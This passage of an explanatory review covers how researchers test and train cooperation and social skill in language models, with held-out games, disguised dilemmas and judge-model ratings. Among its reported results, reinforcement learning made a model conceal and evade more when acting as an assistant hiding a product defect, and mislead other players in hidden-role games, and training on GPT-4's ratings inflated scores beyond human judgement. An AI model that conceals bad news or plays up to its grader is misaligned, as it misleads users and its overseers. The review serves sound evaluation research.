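They conclude that this leaves considerable room for progress. That is likely, but good cooperation would not necessarily produce a score of 1. In the hypothetical strike, a worker's lowest possible total is 12 coins and the highest is 28. If all five workers strike, each earns 24 and scores 0.75. If nobody strikes, each scores 0.25. Only a worker who stays at work while the other four strike scores 1. In such a game, an average of 0.426 would be only about a third of the way from no cooperation to full cooperation. The contest's average also describes one small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how current models would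 score.

The comparison with a simple baseline is more informative. The organisers ran a ready-made agent, the rational agent, on the same scenarios. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a summary from March 2025, says that 15 submissions did better than the best baseline. When Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios, only five agents were clearly better. The two counts are compatible because an agent can rank slightly above the baseline by luck. The leading entry was only 111 points ahead of the rational agent on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. By the usual formula, that means outscoring it in about 65 per cent of comparisons.

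The organisers' labels predicted where agents would struggle. Persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. In ability profiles estimated by the same method as for Melting Pot, persuasion appeared to be the main strength separating the top agents from the baseline.

These estimates are less precise than they seem because the organisers spread eight labels over five games, and some labels apply to only one game. For example, coordination appears only in Pub Coordination, so its apparent negative effect on scores could come from the unexpected closures or anything else peculiar to that game. Low scores may also reflect a theoretical maximum that no agent could realistically reach. Choosing the labels in advance kept the researchers from fitting them to the results,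 but it couldn't separate abilities that always occur together. That would require more games, with the same ability appearing in several games and in different combinations.

After the first round, the best agents played one another. Smith and colleagues sometimes count five finalists and sometimes six, probably because their results for the final cover the five leading entries plus the rational agent.

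The order changed considerably between the first round and the final. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities according to the situation, had the highest Elo rating in the first round and the lowest in the final, below the baseline. Three other ways of combining the results put it fourth out of six. The agent taehun_cgcal, which weighed its expected profit against the common ground between the players, rose from fourth to first. The top five had been within 26 Elo points of one another in the first round, so simply repeating that round could have reordered them. The winner's place in the first round ranged from second to thirteenth, depending on how Smith and colleagues combined the scores. The contest gave stronger evidence that most entries barely improved on the baseline than it did about which of the leading agents was best.

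### The drop that participants reported

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues say that this may indicate overfitting to particular scenarios rather than a fundamental limit on how well current language models can cooperate. If they are right, the average of 0.426 partly reflects how teams developed their agents, and the same model might do better with code less closely fitted to the public scenarios.

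Smith and colleagues don't publish the development scores, however, so readers can't calculate the drop from their paper. One passage describes the Elo ratings as coming from the development phase, but the heading above the same numbers labels them as evaluation results. Elo ratings wouldn't show the drop either way, because they only compare agents with one another and could stay the same even if every agent lost a third of its score at the test.

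Overfitting is a plausible explanation, given two months of daily feedback, but at least four other things could have produced a drop:

- **Harder partners.** The non-cooperative populations appeared only in the evaluation. An agent could do worse with them even if its developers had never seen a public score.
- **A different scale.** Smith and colleagues say themselves that raw scores are not comparable between scenarios. A participant who compared two raw scores may have been comparing different units.
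- **A change of model.** Participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest. Some teams also experimented with other models, including a larger version of Gemma, and had trouble reproducing the official setup on their own computers.
- **Luck.** Teams described the leaderboard as volatile. A team that remembers the best of its 35 scores will probably be disappointed by the next one, even on the same scenarios.

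Separating these explanations would require rerunning each team's final agent on both the public and the held-out scenarios, using the same version of Gemma 2 and the same scoring. Fresh runs on the public scenarios would remove the luck in a team's best leaderboard score. The rational agent, which the teams had not tuned, could then replace the untrained model as the baseline. The generalisation gap would be an agent's lead over the rational agent on the public scenarios minus its lead on the held-out ones, both in rescaled scores.

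Suppose an agent's score falls by 0.18, from 0.60 on the public scenarios to 0.42 on the held-out ones, while the rational agent, which is the untuned baseline, falls by 0.12, from 0.50 to 0.38. About two thirds of the first agent's drop is then probably due to harder scenarios. The remaining 0.06 is the gap, and it would be evidence of overfitting if it recurred across teams and was too large to be chance. This calculation assumes that harder scenarios lower both agents' scores by about the same amount. That might not hold with non-cooperative partners, who could lower the score of an agent built for cooperation more, so those scenarios need a separate average.

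Testing the agents with old partners in new settings, and with new partners in old settings, would show whether the partners or the settings caused the trouble. If the organisers kept the earlier submissions, they could test for overfitting more directly by scoring each team's successive versions on the held-out scenarios. A team whose public score kept rising after its held-out score stopped improving would have overfitted, and the point where the two scores diverged would show how many rounds of feedback that took. Smith and colleagues say that the scenarios and the agents' code are available, so at least the final agents can still be compared.

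## Prosocially trained language models in new and disguised games

The Concordia contest couldn't show whether an agent had reasoned about its situation or had only recognised which of five games it was playing. Simple two-player games allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the wording and the payoffs separately. If a model's cooperation depends on the payoffs, its behaviour should change when they do, but not when only the wording changes.

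### The same game in other words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Paraskevas Lekeas and Giorgos Stamatopoulos had four open models play five versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and was prompted to maximise its own total. In the original version, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. The table shows the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated. Each version keeps the changes from the rows above it.

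| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, with a hint about the equilibrium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hint removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Name removed, neutral description | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every payoff doubled, plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

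The three larger models cooperated in at least 89 per cent of rounds when the moves had their usual names, and in about half or fewer when the names were changed. The smallest model almost never cooperated in the named game, but cooperated in every round of a neutrally described game with rescaled payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos infer that it had been defecting because it recognised the famous game. Developers therefore can't assume that disguising a game makes it a harder test of cooperation.

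The percentages in the bottom row are not far from the 50 per cent that random choices would produce, and they varied widely between runs. When the researchers made each model always give its most likely answer, Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round of the disguised game and Qwen2.5 32B in only 8 per cent. The new labels seem to have made the models play erratically rather than revealed that they were selfish all along.

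The researchers also generated 48 games with random whole-number payoffs. They gave each game a neutral description and randomly assigned the labels Circle and Square to its moves. In the six games that were prisoner's dilemmas, the larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B never exceeded 1 per cent. Llama 3 8B cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds in one dilemma, 31 per cent in another and almost never in the other four.

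Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) in 42 per cent of all 48 games, so it may have worked out that defecting earned more. The figure was 17 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B, 8 per cent for Llama 3 8B and zero for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B may not have understood the disguised dilemmas, so its low cooperation in them is poor evidence about its disposition. A disguised test needs a comprehension check, such as asking which move earns more if the other player chooses Circle.

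Randomly generated games are rarely prisoner's dilemmas. If each player's four payoffs are all different and randomly ordered, only one two-player game in 144 is a prisoner's dilemma, so a developer has to search for them. Even in these games, always cooperating may not earn the pair the most points. In one of the six dilemmas, mutual cooperation gives the players 2 and 5 points, a total of 7, but the pair earns 8 whenever exactly one of them cooperates. Two players who took turns defecting would therefore earn more than two who always cooperated, but would score only 50 per cent on a count of cooperative moves.

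These four models date from 2024, and some newer ones cooperate despite neutral labels. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games with arbitrary option letters. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the sample replies use the words "cooperating" and "defecting", although the rules mention only Option J and Option F. The payoffs were the textbook ones, and the models had evidently recognised the game, so renaming the moves does little to disguise it from such models.

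### Making a disguised twin

A disguised twin is a game with the same incentives as a training game but a different appearance. For example, a designer could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a story about two radio stations on the same frequency. Each station sets its transmitter to "amber" (cooperate) or "violet" (defect), and its payoff is its number of listeners in thousands. The designer multiplies every payoff by 4 and adds 3 to hide the familiar numbers.

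| Your move, other player's move | Training game | Disguised twin | Counter-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate (amber, amber) | 3, 3 | 15, 15 | 15, 15 |
| Cooperate, defect (amber, violet) | 0, 5 | 3, 23 | 3, 23 |
| Defect, cooperate (violet, amber) | 5, 0 | 23, 3 | 23, 3 |
| Defect, defect (violet, violet) | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 19, 19 |

A station still gets more listeners by choosing violet, whether the other chooses amber (23,000 rather than 15,000) or violet (7,000 rather than 3,000), and both still do better with two ambers than with two violets. If the game repeats, the designer should also check that steady cooperation beats taking turns at choosing violet. It does here, because two ambers bring in 30,000 listeners in total and a mixed pair only 26,000.

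The designer must use the same multiplier for both players. Different multipliers would leave a selfish player's incentives unchanged but could change which outcome gives the group the highest total. If only the first player's payoffs in the training game were ten times larger, mutual cooperation would yield 33 points in total, while the first player defecting against a cooperator would yield 50. A model trained to maximise the group's total should then let the first player exploit it, so the game would no longer test what the model had learned.

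The counter-task changes one outcome. If both stations choose violet, each now gets 19,000 listeners, so violet is better for each station and for the pair. A model that has learned to read the payoffs should switch to violet. If it still picks amber, it has probably learned to choose whichever option sounds restrained or comes first in the list. Shuffling the order of the options between prompts helps separate these two explanations.

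*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models changed how often they cooperated when the experimenters multiplied every payoff by a constant, which in theory makes no difference to a player's preferences. This is another reason to measure gains against the untrained model on both the original game and its twin.

The twin should also present its payoffs in the same way as the original. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to everyday stories about social dilemmas, 14 models chose the best action for the group 10.6 percentage points less often on average. On 490 prisoner's dilemmas that consisted of payoffs alone, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time. If a model is trained on stories and tested on payoff tables, the change in format alone might therefore make it cooperate less, which could be mistaken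 for a failure to transfer what it learned. Testing several twins that each change one feature would show which changes matter.

### Training on documents about people

The models in these experiments had no special training in cooperation. Kumar and colleagues, whose trust games and fishery were described earlier, did train models to be prosocial, but without games. They trained them on invented news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar texts, a kind of material Anthropic has also used to train Claude.

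The researchers had a language model write each document in four versions, with the same task, setting and genre but a different account of why people use AI chatbots. In the prosocial version of a policy brief about literature reviews, for example, researchers use chatbots to make findings accessible for public benefit. In the antisocial version, they use chatbots to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. Another version describes people who pursue their own careers honestly, and the last describes people who only want to finish the task. Each version's set contained 12,358 training documents, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set.

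The test games therefore differed from the training documents in format and subject. The other players were often new too, since the documents were about chatbot users and the games also involved strangers, AI agents and people sharing a lake.

In the trust game, the model starts with $10, and whatever it sends triples before it reaches the other player. In some versions, a random device decides how much comes back. The table shows how much the models sent after seeing a record of ten earlier exchanges.

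| Who decides the return, and the record | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|
| A person, generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A chatbot user, generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device, generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person, exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device, exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial copies had learned to distrust people, especially chatbot users, but they were quite willing to send money when a device controlled the return. Averaging the five rows would have hidden this difference.

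The fourth row also works as a counter-task for the prosocial copies. They sent nothing to somebody who had exploited three previous partners but $4.30 to somebody who had exploited ten, so more evidence of exploitation led to more generosity. Sending money may be prosocial, but it is hard to see this pattern as good judgement about whom to trust.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments on OLMo-3.1-32B, a model from a different family. The main contrast recurred, with the prosocial copies sending $3.4 to a stranger and the antisocial ones $1.1. But when a device with an exploitative record controlled the return, the prosocial copies sent more ($6.5 against $3.5), whereas in Qwen the antisocial copies sent more. The antisocial OLMo copies also sent a stranger less than the original OLMo did ($2.3), which was not true of the antisocial Qwen copies. A developer who tested only Qwen could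 easily have mistaken results specific to that model for effects of the documents.

Whether prosocial training appears to help in the fishery game depends heavily on the baseline. Groups of the original Qwen model kept the lake alive for the full twelve months in all five runs. Groups of five prosocial copies did so in only 6 of 15 runs, which was worse than the original model but better than groups of five antisocial copies, which never lasted the year. When a group had one prosocial copy and four untrained ones, it survived in 14 of 15 runs, and the prosocial copy took the sustainable 10 tons in the first month, as the untrained copies did.

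Part of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than social behaviour. Training on documents made the models prone to answering in the wrong format. A short round of extra training, also given to the original model, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The OLMo results are inconclusive on this point because untrained OLMo groups collapsed about half the time.

### Training on one game and testing on others

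*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, directly on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt never named the game and called the moves "action1" and "action2". The model's training partner played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

The researchers compared several rewards. The deontological reward, based on a rule, subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against a player who had just cooperated. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. After 1,000 rounds of training, each model played the prisoner's dilemma and four games with different incentives, all with a partner who moved at random. The moves had new names, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting.

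The agent trained on the rule almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games, though it mostly defected after its partner defected. The utilitarian agent nearly always cooperated, whatever its partner did and whatever the payoffs were. This worked well in most of the games, but not in Defective Coordination, where the best outcome for the group sometimes requires defecting. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to cooperate, which maximises the total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than to maximise the total payoff in whichever game it was playing.

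A test limited to games where cooperation is best would have missed this, and so would a test scored by the deontological rule. The utilitarian agent did as well on that rule as the agent trained on it, because an agent that always cooperates never breaks a rule against defecting.

The agents also seem to have partly learned the format. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the agents' behaviour changed, and they concluded that the model couldn't reason about the two labels in reverse. They also gave the trained agents prompts that asked for one of the two actions but contained no payoffs to respond to. The agents still tended to choose as they had in training, especially when the prompts mentioned a game or another agent's last move.

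The new labels don't rule out this explanation, because cooperating was the lower-numbered action in both training and the test. An agent that had learned to "choose the lower number" would have cooperated in all five games. This rule can't explain why the deontological agent defected after defections, but it could explain most of what the utilitarian agent did. Labeling cooperation "action4" in half of the test prompts would have distinguished the rule from a concern for the group.

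*MoralReason* (2025) criticises the experiment for a similar reason, arguing that the training and test games are too alike to prove generalisation. This seems right about the utilitarian agent, but the deontological agent's result does show that a conditional rule can still hold when payoffs change, though only within one prompt format.

*Pedagogical Games* reports a test much further from training. A model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments in the best case. The improvement appeared after training on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a pool that grows and is then divided equally among everyone, but not after training on two-player reciprocity games, a category that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also required games whose complexity suited the model's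 ability. The contrast between the two kinds of game suggests that the choice of training game matters a great deal, and that tests close to training may not be enough to identify the right one.

### Longer histories

A model can also cooperate in a single decision but stop cooperating as an interaction continues. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined this in seven families of open models, comparing three released versions from each: the base model, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. The post-training was ordinary and did not particularly emphasize cooperation. Copies of each version played seven kinds of social dilemma for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty.

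| Version | Average change in cooperation with the longer history | Families in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| Trained further on preferences or rewards | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

These averages cover the six games with two possible actions. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a model that withdraws in response to one defection gives its partner a reason to withdraw too. When both can see forty rounds, neither may readily start cooperating again.

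Testing only single decisions could have been misleading. In the public goods game, the versions with further training cooperated 8.6 points more than the demonstration-trained ones in a single decision, but 0.8 points less in repeated play. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, they went from 2.7 points ahead in a single decision to 7.3 points behind in repeated play. Repeated play shifted the comparison against the versions with further training in all seven families for the volunteer's dilemma, but in only five for the public goods game.

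The base models may seem steady partly because their choices depend little on the game. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about 54 per cent of the time whether cooperating meant giving up a little or a lot relative to its benefits. A model that chose almost at random would do much the same, and a longer history wouldn't affect it either. Near-random choice can't be the full explanation, because the base models cooperated far more often in some other games, and two of the seven did respond to longer histories.

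Less cooperation is also not always worse. In the volunteer's dilemma, extra volunteers lower their own payoffs without adding any benefit for the group, so a group that volunteers less may be better off. But in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, where every contribution raises the group's total, the post-trained models earned less on average than the base models. The results from these two games support the worry about post-training more clearly than the six-game average does.

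Behaviour at the end of a game is also worth measuring separately. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first of Affonso's ten rounds and never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Neither a held-out set that stopped at round nine nor an average over all ten rounds would have shown this difference.

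### Checking that a test has the intended structure

Someone has to read a game written as a story to check it, whereas a program can check a table of payoffs. Even after several rounds of improving the instructions, Chan and colleagues rejected 34 of 80 crowdworker-written stories that were meant to be prisoner's dilemmas. Many of the rejected stories described other games, such as chicken or a stag hunt.

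Three paid contractors answered a list of questions about each scenario that a language model had written, and the majority answer counted. The researchers then answered the same questions for 20 scenarios of each type. They disagreed with the majority on at least one question in 28 per cent of the scenarios about dividing something and 30 per cent of those about punishment. The 85 per cent already mentioned for the prisoner's dilemma is the same measure and refers to 17 of the 20 rechecked scenarios, not to the share of all bad scenarios that slipped through. The contractors had received regular feedback on their mistakes, so a quick briefing would probably not have solved the problem.

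Model raters did about as well as human contractors in a small comparison on 30 punishment scenarios, measured against the researchers' own judgements. On one group of questions, the contractors accepted two of the four bad scenarios in the sample, and a GPT-3 model accepted all four. On another group, the model accepted no bad scenarios but rejected eight good ones. The comparison left out the prisoner's dilemma, the game on which the contractors had done worst. Current models are much more capable, but their accuracy as raters still needs checking against scenarios of known structure.

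Each kind of error distorts a test score differently. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a selfish player who expects the other to defect will cooperate. If the scenario is labeled a prisoner's dilemma, that cooperation looks generous. In a stag hunt, cooperating pays only if the other player also cooperates, so a model that doesn't cooperate may be cautious rather than selfish.

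Mislabelled games can also produce a generalisation gap where there is no overfitting. Suppose training raises a model's cooperation in real prisoner's dilemmas from 40 to 80 per cent, on training tasks and new ones alike. Of 100 held-out scenarios, 60 are real dilemmas and 40 are mislabelled games like the violet counter-task, in which defecting is better for everyone. The model cooperates no more in those 40 than it did before training, which is correct. But its measured gain on the held-out set is then 24 points instead of 40, a gap of 16. A model that had become more cooperative everywhere, even where cooperation helps nobody, would gain the full 40 points and show no gap, so a developer who chose the model with the smaller gap would choose the worse one.

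Chan and colleagues broke the prisoner's dilemma into three separately checkable conditions: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and defecting benefits one player at the other's expense. Their scenario writers had to justify each condition. A stricter check would hide the intended game from the raters and ask them only to rank the four outcomes for each player. A program could then identify the game from these rankings, and the developer could discard any scenario whose identified game differs from its label.

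## Training social skill: held-out games, datasets and judges

Social skill is the ability to achieve one's aims with other people, for example by persuading them or working out what they know. It is a capability rather than a prosocial disposition, since con artists need it too. But models can overfit when trained in social skill in the same ways as in prosocial training, and several experiments report scores from successive points in training. These scores show how a validation set helps developers decide when to stop training, and why they still need a test set afterwards.

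### Choosing a checkpoint with held-out games

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models on hidden-role games, where four to six players form two teams and most don't know who is on which. In Werewolves, two werewolves kill a player each night, and every day the survivors talk and vote to execute someone. The other players, the villagers, win if they get rid of both werewolves. The other training games were Undercover and Insider. The rules determine who wins, so training needed no judge model. The researchers held out Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, which have different rules but also depend on finding or being a hidden player.

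The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on turns from games that stronger models had won, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for winning. During reinforcement learning, it played one seat on a team with frozen copies of the fine-tuned model, against a team played by the larger Gemma-3-27B. The researchers evaluated each checkpoint by having it play a whole team against Gemma in 360 episodes of the training games and 360 of the held-out games, always from the same starting positions.

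| Stage | Wins, training games | Wins, held-out games | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% | – |
| Fine-tuned on winning turns | 56.7% | 39.7% | 22.3 points |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% | 32.0 points |
| After 240 steps | 85.6% | 44.7% | 46.2 points |

Fine-tuning improved play only in the training games. The first 180 steps of reinforcement learning improved play in both the training and held-out games, but the next 60 raised the training score by 4.5 points and lowered the held-out score by 9.7. A developer who looked only at the training games would have kept the last checkpoint. He et al. kept the 180-step checkpoint and conclude that selecting checkpoints by held-out performance is essential. Of the three trained versions, the fine-tuned model has the smallest gap between training and held-out scores but also the lowest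 held-out score, so choosing by the gap would also have picked the wrong model.

The late decline was concentrated in two of the six held-out roles. In Resistance, two spies try to sabotage missions by secretly playing "fail" cards. After 180 steps the model won 52 of 60 episodes as the spies and played the fail card on 98 per cent of missions. After 240 steps it won 27 and played the card on 60 per cent. In Chameleon, one player doesn't know the secret word but can still win after being caught by guessing it. The model's wins in this role fell from 58 to 40, and in one episode it said it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed its own clue. The two roles together lost 43 wins, but the whole held-out set lost only about 35, so the other four roles improved slightly overall. With only three held-out games, a drop in two roles was enough to change which checkpoint looked best.

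### Validation games reported as a test

He and colleagues chose the checkpoint using the same games on which they report 54.4 per cent, so that figure is a validation score. The main experiment had no separate test games. They acknowledge this limitation and say that separate validation games would have made the choice of checkpoint independent of the reported results.

The researchers' repeat runs give some idea of how much the choice of when to stop training mattered. When they repeated the training, the model scored 81.4 per cent on the training games, almost the same as before. Its held-out score peaked at 51.4 per cent after 60 steps, then fell to 38.1 per cent by step 180, slightly below the untrained model. If the researchers had decided beforehand to stop at 180 steps, their two runs would have averaged about 46 per cent on the held-out games.

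They also trained ten models with a lighter recipe that used half as many episodes per step, and scored them all at 240 steps. The models averaged 75.0 per cent on the training games and 45.8 per cent on the held-out games, where scores ranged from 40.6 to 50.8. All ten beat the fine-tuned model's 39.7 per cent, so some of the improvement carries over to held-out games. But their average gain over that model was 6 points, compared with 15 for the selected checkpoint. Although the different recipes make the comparison inexact, about 46 per cent seems a better estimate of what a new run would achieve than 54.

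The two main runs differed by 16 points at the same step. That is too much to be explained by luck within the episodes, since a win rate based on 360 episodes has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The selected checkpoint is therefore probably better than its rerun at these three games, but it would have to be tested on other games to find out whether it is better at hidden-role games in general. The ten lighter runs didn't show the main run's late decline, but they may have stopped too early to reach it, because 240 of their steps contain only as many episodes as 120 of the main run's.

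The same problem affects the comparison between training methods. When one model controlled a whole team during training, it reached 80.3 per cent on the training games but levelled off near 47 per cent on the held-out ones. He and colleagues prefer training a single seat, partly because it reached 54.4 per cent on the held-out games. However, the two single-seat runs averaged about 47 per cent at 180 steps, so the apparent advantage may come from one unusually good run.

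Tests with a different opponent provide a partial check, although they reuse the same games. Reinforcement learning raised the held-out win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which never appeared in training, from 31.9 to 37.5 per cent. Across all six games, the model's win rate against Qwen rose from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent when it had to find the hidden players, but stayed at 37.5 per cent when it had to hide. Against Gemma, its win rate when hiding had risen from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent, so it had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular. Its rating also rose on a wider set of 17 games, but the gain came from hidden-role games. Its results in simple payoff-table games, bluffing games and social-strategy games did not change significantly.

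Training did not make the model more honest. When hiding, it accused players it knew to be innocent in 22 per cent of its speeches before reinforcement learning and 40 per cent after 240 steps. The researchers also tested it as an assistant with an incentive to hide bad news, such as a product defect. Outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 per cent of dialogues, but concealment and evasion rose from 27 to 45 per cent, and truthful answers did not become more common. A developer who counted only outright lies would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

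### Theory of mind: large gains that did not transfer

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, including when they are mistaken. In a typical test, someone puts an object in a box and leaves the room. Somebody else then moves the object, and the question is where the first person will look for it. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets of such questions, separately and in every combination.

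HiToM uses stories generated from templates, FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM uses stories designed to be hard for language models. Each dataset supplied 900 questions for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. The researchers chose checkpoints by validation score and held out a fourth dataset, OpenToM, as a proper test set, which He and colleagues' main experiment lacked.

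| Test questions | Untrained, reasoning before answering | Trained on that dataset alone | Trained on all three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 27.0% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| HiToM | 44.4% | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| OpenToM (held out) | 59.2% | – | 59.4% |

The seven trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent on OpenToM. Over the ten passes through the training data, accuracy kept rising on the trained datasets but stayed flat or fell on the others. Sarangi and Salam call this a classic sign of overfitting. An earlier checkpoint would not have helped much, because scores on the held-out questions did not rise early in training.

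The models had overfitted to the datasets, perhaps to their story templates or ways of asking. Memorising the training questions would not explain the high scores in the first three rows, because those scores come from new questions. The best evidence of overfitting comes from HiToM, whose questions range from first-order beliefs (what Anna thinks) to fourth-order ones (what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks). Sarangi and Salam trained a model on the first three orders and held out the fourth. Its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 34.2 to 94.2 per cent, but it scored only 73.3 per cent on first-order questions, which should be easier and were for the untrained model.

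They infer that the model had found regularities in the templates that are more useful in the complicated questions. Another result supports this. A model trained only on fourth-order questions fell from 65.8 to 35.0 per cent on first-order ones, which is hard to reconcile with a real understanding of nested beliefs. If the fourth-order questions had been the only held-out set, the experiment would have shown a 60-point gain on unseen, harder tasks. Holding out the most difficult items does not help detect overfitting if they share an exploitable pattern with the training items.

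A change of format might explain some of the missing transfer. FANToM has two-option questions and questions that ask for a list of everyone who knows a certain fact, both about the same conversations. The model trained on the two-option questions scored 91.5 per cent on them but 40.9 per cent on the lists, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0. A model could understand who knows what and still produce incomplete lists. But the untrained model scored 27 per cent on the two-option questions, where guessing would give about 50, so it must have been systematically choosing the wrong option. A simpler possible explanation is therefore that training mainly taught the model to choose the other option, which would not help with lists.

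OpenToM changes both the stories and the question types, so it can't show which change prevented transfer. Researchers could test each change separately by asking FANToM's two-option questions about OpenToM's stories, and OpenToM's questions about FANToM's conversations.

Sarangi and Salam were right to compare the trained models with an untrained model prompted to reason before answering. Without that reasoning, the untrained model scored only 29.6 per cent on the list questions, so the best trained model's 45.9 per cent would have looked like a 16-point gain from transfer. Most of this apparent gain comes from reasoning first, which does not require training.

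Their result does not rule out small amounts of transfer, because OpenToM's 600 questions give each score a margin of error of about four points either way. The average also hides differences between question types. The model trained on FANToM improved from 79 to 90 per cent on first-order questions about an object's location, but did slightly worse on two of the other three types. With seven models and 100 questions of this type, one increase of that size could be due to chance.

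*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on OpenToM from 56.7 to 93.0 per cent, so a ceiling near 60 per cent for small models is unlikely to explain Sarangi and Salam's flat score. The result would contradict their conclusion only if the training had excluded OpenToM. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models more consistent at theory of mind without giving them new ways to reason. If so, gains on held-out questions should appear mainly on those the original model sometimes answered correctly.

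### When the judge is part of the training

Most social situations have no rule that determines who succeeded, so researchers often use a model as the judge. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a role-playing environment in which two agents receive characters and private goals, then talk for up to 20 turns. In one scenario, a buyer wants to pay $80 for an antique chair and the seller wants $90. GPT-4 then rates each agent on seven dimensions, including whether it kept its secrets, whether the relationship improved, and how far it achieved its goal (scored from 0 to 10).

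When models played the characters, GPT-4's ratings of goal completion had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, but for keeping secrets the correlation was only 0.22. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it tended to give higher scores. None of these models had been trained to earn high ratings from GPT-4.

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) then used GPT-4's ratings to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 invented new scenarios, played both characters, and rated the conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on the conversations rated highly for goal completion, a step called behaviour cloning. They then had the resulting model talk with itself and fine-tuned it again on the 20% of those conversations that GPT-4 rated highest, a step called self-reinforcement.

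The test scenarios did not overlap with the training scenarios, but GPT-4 also graded the test. Wang and colleagues therefore had people rate 28 of each model's conversations, all from the 14 hardest scenarios. The table shows the average goal completion scores for this sample.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
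| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 as the agent | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The full training raised Mistral's score by 2.46 points when GPT-4 was the judge, bringing it almost level with GPT-4's own score. Mistral's score from human raters rose by 1.40 points, little more than half as much, and remained almost a point behind GPT-4's.

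GPT-4 may prefer conversations in its own style, which Mistral had learned to imitate, but that probably explains only part of the overrating. GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by 0.64 points relative to people, less than half as much as it overrated those of the fully trained model. Selecting training data by GPT-4's ratings probably added to the overrating, because the highest-rated conversations include both good ones and mediocre ones that GPT-4 overrates, and fine-tuning teaches the model to produce more of both.

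The size of the effect is uncertain. The human-rated gain was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), and GPT-4's ratings rose by only 1.50 points on a larger sample of 140 conversations. The correlation between GPT-4 and human ratings fell from 0.76 for the untrained model to 0.58 for the fully trained one, but with only 28 conversations, that drop could be due to chance. The growing gap between GPT-4's average ratings and the human ones is more convincing, because it appears at each stage of training.

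The formula for the generalisation gap shows why new scenarios can't detect this kind of overfitting. Suppose that a judge's average score equals the true quality of the conversations, *Q*, plus a bias, *b*, and that training changes both. If the bias changes equally on the training tasks *T* and the held-out tasks *H*, the gap is

$$
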